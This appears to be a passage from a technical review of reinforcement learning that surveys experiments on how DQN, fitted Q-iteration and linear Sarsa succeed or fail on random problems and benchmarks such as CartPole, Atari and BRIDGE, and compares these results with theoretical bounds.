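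One set of tests used grid worlds in which the agent starts in one corner and the other three corners give rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The 4 × 4 grid had four random features and the 5 × 5 grid had five. With these features, standard value iteration and Q-learning produced greedy policies with a value of zero in 9 of 10 trials on the smaller grid and in all 10 on the larger one. Policy-class value iteration found policies almost as good as the unrestricted optimum.

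The guarantee takes a lot of computation. For two actions and d features, the bound on the computation per iteration contains the number of states raised to the power 2d. With 1,000 states and 10 features, that factor is 10^60, although the actual number of sets can be far smaller. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest heuristics that need less computation but have no guarantee, such as keeping only the most promising sets or making the targets consistent within each batch of data. They also note that consistent values often have a larger Bellman error than ordinary ones, so an algorithm that only reduces the Bellman error may move away from the best policy its features can express.

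## Experiments on random problems and benchmarks

Researchers chose the rewards and features of the small worked cases to make learning fail, so those cases do not show how common failure is. Experiments on random problems and standard benchmarks give a better idea. Most of these experiments train deep networks, which learn their features along with their weights, so the theorems about linear Q-functions do not directly apply.

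### Deep Q-networks on random problems

Gopalan and Thoppe generated 100 random problems with 10 states and 10 actions. They drew every reward and transition probability uniformly between 0 and 1, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. In each run they picked one of these problems, gave a DQN random initial weights, and compared its greedy policies before and after a fixed amount of training. More than half the runs ended with a worse policy than they began with, and about a fifth with a much worse one.

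Replacing the initial network with another random one would produce a worse policy in half the runs. By this measure, training with DQN did no better.

That is surprising, because these problems are easy. Every action leads to nearly the same mixture of next states, so the choice of action typically changes the expected value of the next state by only 0.01 to 0.02, while immediate rewards have a standard deviation of 0.29. An agent that took the action with the highest immediate reward in each state would be close to optimal, earning about 0.91 per step, compared with 0.5 for a random policy. It could find that policy from a table of 100 average rewards.

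The result therefore suggests that something in the set-up prevented DQN from learning even the rewards, perhaps the training budget, the step size or the way the network receives the state. Gopalan and Thoppe list the settings for their linear examples but not for these runs. They use their differential inclusion to argue that tuning is not the underlying cause, but that argument covers linear features and infinitely long training, while these runs used neural networks and a fixed budget. For a lookup table, Q* is the only possible limit under their theorem.

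The percentages are also hard to generalize to other problems. When rewards are random and independent, a network can't use similarity between states to estimate their values, while in most applications similar states have similar values. But most applications also require much more planning ahead.

### Rare failures on simple benchmarks

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) saw DQN fail catastrophically in a small share of runs in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away and collected huge penalties until the episode timed out. In Cliff World, some agents stayed in a corner forever and others learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

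Such failures are easy to miss. On PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, about 5 per cent of DQN runs performed very badly. Ten runs have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of including none of these, so an experimenter who stops at ten will usually overestimate the average and underestimate the spread. Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs to capture the variation and 30 to estimate the mean accurately. Some common practices hide the failures. The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of runs, and a short limit on episode length limits how badly a policy can score.

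The average return may not describe a typical agent. Of 1,000 DQN agents trained on Mountain Car, most finished with a return near −450 and a smaller group finished near −250, for an average of about −425.

Results can also depend heavily on the reward design. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) trained a DQN on the game's first level with a reward of 0.5 per step of progress and −50 for dying. After 10,000 episodes it won only 10.6 per cent of the time, and its performance rose and collapsed repeatedly with all five random seeds. Adding a reward of 3 for hitting question blocks raised the win rate to 93.4 per cent. The paper attributes the first result to a replay buffer full of deaths, but the comparison changed only the rewards, so it is stronger evidence that the reward matters than that the buffer was the cause. Under a third design, which also rewarded killing enemies,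 DQN won 76.4 per cent of the time and did worse than all three lookup-table agents.

#### Failure with nearly exact targets

In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025), Wissmann, Hein and colleagues studied CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They started from fitted Q-iteration with a small neural network and 20,000 recorded transitions, then removed sources of error one at a time. They counted a policy as successful if it balanced the pole for 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting states.

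| Regression targets | Share of 100 iterations with a successful policy |
|---|---|
| The network's own estimates of later rewards | 3.8% |
| Returns simulated with a learned model | 23.1% |
| Returns simulated with the true dynamics | 28% |

The last version, approximate policy iteration with almost exact values, was still unstable. In one run, the policy from iteration 18 balanced the pole from every starting state, but performance collapsed at iteration 19. Refitting the same targets from 100 random initialisations produced policies of very different quality, and neither training error nor validation error predicted which ones would be good.

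Wissmann and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the true Q-function. They plotted it along 10,000 pole angles and found that it jumped between neighbouring angles. The network learned an average that lost this detail. They conclude that learning Q-values by regression can be ill-posed even in a simple problem.

That conclusion may be too strong. Their plots show the Q-functions of particular policies, not Q*. Q* is the best discounted reward over all action sequences, and the reward of any one sequence changes continuously with the starting angle unless the pole or cart reaches a limit that ends the episode. Q* can therefore be continuous where a policy's Q-function jumps.

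Small action gaps may also contribute. Near the upright position, a wrong push barely lowers the return if the agent corrects it on the next step, so a small regression error can reverse the ranking of the two pushes. Several wrong pushes in a row can end the episode. The general bound for approximate policy iteration does not rule this out. With γ = 0.99 and perfect coverage, it allows a loss of up to 19,800 times the root-mean-square error. Since no value exceeds 100 here, the bound is uninformative unless the error is below about 0.005.

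### Policy churn

A greedy policy can change constantly without losing performance. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared Atari agents before and after a single update. One update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states in DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, and about 6 per cent in R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. At 10 per cent per update, the greedy action in each state would change a million times on average over ten million updates. Schaul and colleagues also surveyed more than 50 practitioners, whose median estimate was that it takes 1,000 updates to change the action in 10 per cent of states.

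This resembles chattering, but limited features do not appear to be the cause. The networks were flexible enough to represent the values of neighbouring policies, and making them deeper or wider increased the churn. Schaul and colleagues trained agents normally for 50 million frames and then changed one component at a time. Churn persisted when they fixed the data distribution and when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with observed returns. It fell sharply only when they froze the learned features and trained a linear function of them.

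Churn also fell under a learning rule that widens the gaps between estimates by lowering those of inferior actions, as one might expect from the gap lemma.

Churn can even help the agent explore. DoubleDQN still learned well in many games without random actions (ε = 0), but performance often collapsed when the agent also chose its actions with the target network. That network changed only every 120,000 frames, so neither churn nor random actions varied the agent's behaviour. In Pong, the greedy action kept changing in about 5 per cent of states per update after performance had levelled off, which is possible because many choices in Pong barely affect the score. How often the policy changes is therefore a poor measure of policy loss.

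### Linear learning on Atari

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) ran the largest test of a linear method covered here, in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*. They used Sarsa(λ), a version of SARSA that also passes each error back to recently visited state-action pairs. Their features were hand-designed but the same for every game. Each feature is 1 or 0 depending on whether, for example, a patch of one colour is at a given distance from a patch of another, with both on the current screen or one on an earlier screen. About 115 million features are possible, but most never occur.

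They trained 24 agents per game for 200 million frames each. DQN's published scores came from one run per game, using the best weights found during training. On 49 games, the comparison was as follows:

| | Games with a higher score than DQN | Games with at least 75% of the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Middle linear agent of 24 | 21 | 20 |
| Best linear agent of 24 | 32 | 34 |
| DQN | – | 29 |

The middle agent is more representative, and Liang and colleagues judged the linear method competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall. The linear method was also less stable than these scores suggest. In the game Up 'n Down, many of the 24 agents improved steadily, then suddenly got much worse and never recovered. Most of them had earlier played much better than their final average. Liang and colleagues also note that SARSA seems far less likely to diverge on Atari than Q-learning, which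 fits Gordon's proof that the weights of a version of SARSA stay bounded.

None of the theorems explains the good scores. With 115 million features, the guarantee for learning by exploration is vacuous unless the inherent Bellman error is below about 0.0001 of the largest return. Far fewer features matter in any one game, but nobody designed them to be closed under Bellman backups.

These scores are out of date, since later deep agents such as Rainbow and MuZero have far surpassed the original DQN. The experiment still shows that fixed features can support good policies in large problems. The more recent linear experiments described in earlier sections, such as Duan and Wainwright's on Mountain Car, are much smaller.

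### How often fitted Q-iteration diverges

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used eight problems small enough to solve exactly, including grid worlds and coarse versions of Pendulum and Mountain Car. Because they knew Q* and the transition probabilities, they could run fitted Q-iteration with exact backups on every state-action pair. The Q-functions were neural networks with two hidden layers of various sizes.

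Only 0.9 per cent of the runs diverged, but poor solutions were more common. For each network size, Fu and colleagues compared the error of the solution that fitted Q-iteration found with the error of the best fit to Q* in the same class. Large networks came close to the best fit, but small networks often ended far from it. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because the network has to represent every Q-function on the way to the solution as well as the solution.

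They describe this difference as roughly the inherent Bellman error, but the two can have different values. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example with γ = 0.5, fitted Q-iteration converges to the exact values, so the difference is zero. The inherent Bellman error is 1/6 if estimates stay between −1 and 1, because it also counts backups of estimates other than the one the algorithm converges to.

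A low rate of divergence on small problems does not show that divergence is rare on large ones. Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, showed that DQN can diverge in realistic settings and that earlier gradient-based methods with convergence guarantees can fail on simple tasks. Their modified DQN is guaranteed to converge and works with discount factors around 0.9998, for which 1/(1−γ) is 5,000. It learned several difficult Atari games that DQN did not.

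### Which benchmarks are easy

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested whether theoretical bounds can predict where deep reinforcement learning succeeds. Their data set, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic problems from Atari, the Procgen games and the MiniGrid grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. They listed every state of each problem, up to tens of millions, to compute the optimal policy and each bound exactly. Within five million steps, DQN found an optimal policy in 117 of the problems, and PPO, a policy-gradient method, did so in 95.

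They also computed the Q-function of a policy that picks every action at random. Acting greedily on this Q-function was optimal in 104 of the 155 problems, including 80 of the 95 that PPO solved and 24 of the 60 that it did not.

Their algorithm GORP exploits this property. At each step of the episode it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m episodes of random play, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes T²Aᵏm samples, which equals T²A^H for

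H = k + log_A m

Laidlaw and colleagues call the smallest H that works the effective horizon. It differs from 1/(1−γ), which often has the same name. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million samples, compared with about 10^25 in the worst case. DQN and PPO each needed fewer than 1.5 million samples.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested how well several measures predicted the number of samples DQN needed. One was the covering length, the number of random episodes that gives a 50% chance of trying every state-action pair. Another was the planning window, the number of steps ahead the agent must consider if it ignores all later rewards.

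| Predictor | Rank correlation with DQN's sample count | Typical factor between the two | Accuracy in predicting whether DQN succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.15 | 55 billion | 76% |
| Covering length | 0.27 | 3.9 million | 85% |
| Planning window | 0.58 | 80,000 | 85% |
| States × actions × steps | 0.31 | 31 | 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.74 | 67 | 86% |
| PPO's sample count | 0.77 | 2.3 | 99% |

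The effective horizon ranked problems by difficulty almost as well as PPO's own results. It predicted success or failure only slightly better than the older quantities did, and always predicting success would be right 75 per cent of the time. When Laidlaw and colleagues added extra rewards to the grid worlds to speed up learning, the effective horizon predicted the change in PPO's sample count better than the planning window did. For DQN, the planning window predicted the change better, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.35 for the effective horizon.

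#### Random transitions and function approximation

In the follow-up *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the same problems random by repeating the previous action with probability 25 per cent at each step. Their algorithm, SQIRL, estimates the random policy's Q-function by regression on complete returns, applies at most a few rounds of fitted Q-iteration, and acts greedily on the result.

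With neural networks, SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 problems, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It solved no problem that both DQN and PPO failed to solve. SQIRL had an advantage in tuning, because Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the best k and the smallest sufficient m separately for each problem.

Its design avoids much of the instability of fitted Q-iteration. The experiments used k ≤ 5, so at most four regressions used estimated values as targets. In the two-state example without discounting, four rounds only about double an error. If the problem is a linear MDP with d features, the number of samples that SQIRL needs for a loss of ε is roughly

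k T³ d A^H̄ / ε, where H̄ = k + log_A(1/Δ²)

Here Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best and next-best actions under the Q-function that SQIRL estimates. This guarantee covers linear Q-functions, which the experiments did not use.

In the impossibility theorem by Weisz and colleagues, the hard problem has one hidden good action, and acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function is also optimal. The problem is hard because the agent has to try most of the actions, and there are about 485 million of them in the earlier example. The benchmark problems in BRIDGE have between 3 and 18 actions.

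### Measurements of the theorems' assumptions

These experiments measure some of the quantities in the theorems, but usually in a different form.

The covering length depends on how well random play covers every state-action pair, whereas the mildest guarantees require only good coverage of an optimal policy. It predicted DQN's sample count poorly, which suggests that DQN often succeeds without covering every pair. Fu and colleagues tested the choice of data more directly and found that uniform weights were among the best when backups were exact and used all pairs. With limited data from a replay buffer and networks with 16 units per layer, uniform weights gave 19 per cent of the optimal return, weighting by the optimal policy's visits gave 30 per cent, and weighting by the current policy's visits gave 45 per cent. Covering an optimal policy was therefore not enough for fitted Q-iteration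 to do well.

Schaul and colleagues measured action gaps in a network's estimates, which can differ greatly from the gaps in Q*. Laidlaw and colleagues used gaps in the random policy's Q-function, or in that function after a few backups. Neither is the gap that the theorems about Q* require.

None of these studies measured realizability or inherent Bellman error for a linear feature set on a benchmark. The closest study is the comparison by Fu and colleagues, which used neural networks and tracked only the Q-functions that one algorithm produced.

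BRIDGE makes some of these measurements possible because Q* is known exactly for its 155 problems. The action gaps can be computed directly from Q*. For a given set of features, finding the linear Q-function with the smallest maximum distance from Q* is a linear program, though a very large one for problems with millions of states. The inherent Bellman error is harder to compute because it requires a search over all weight vectors.
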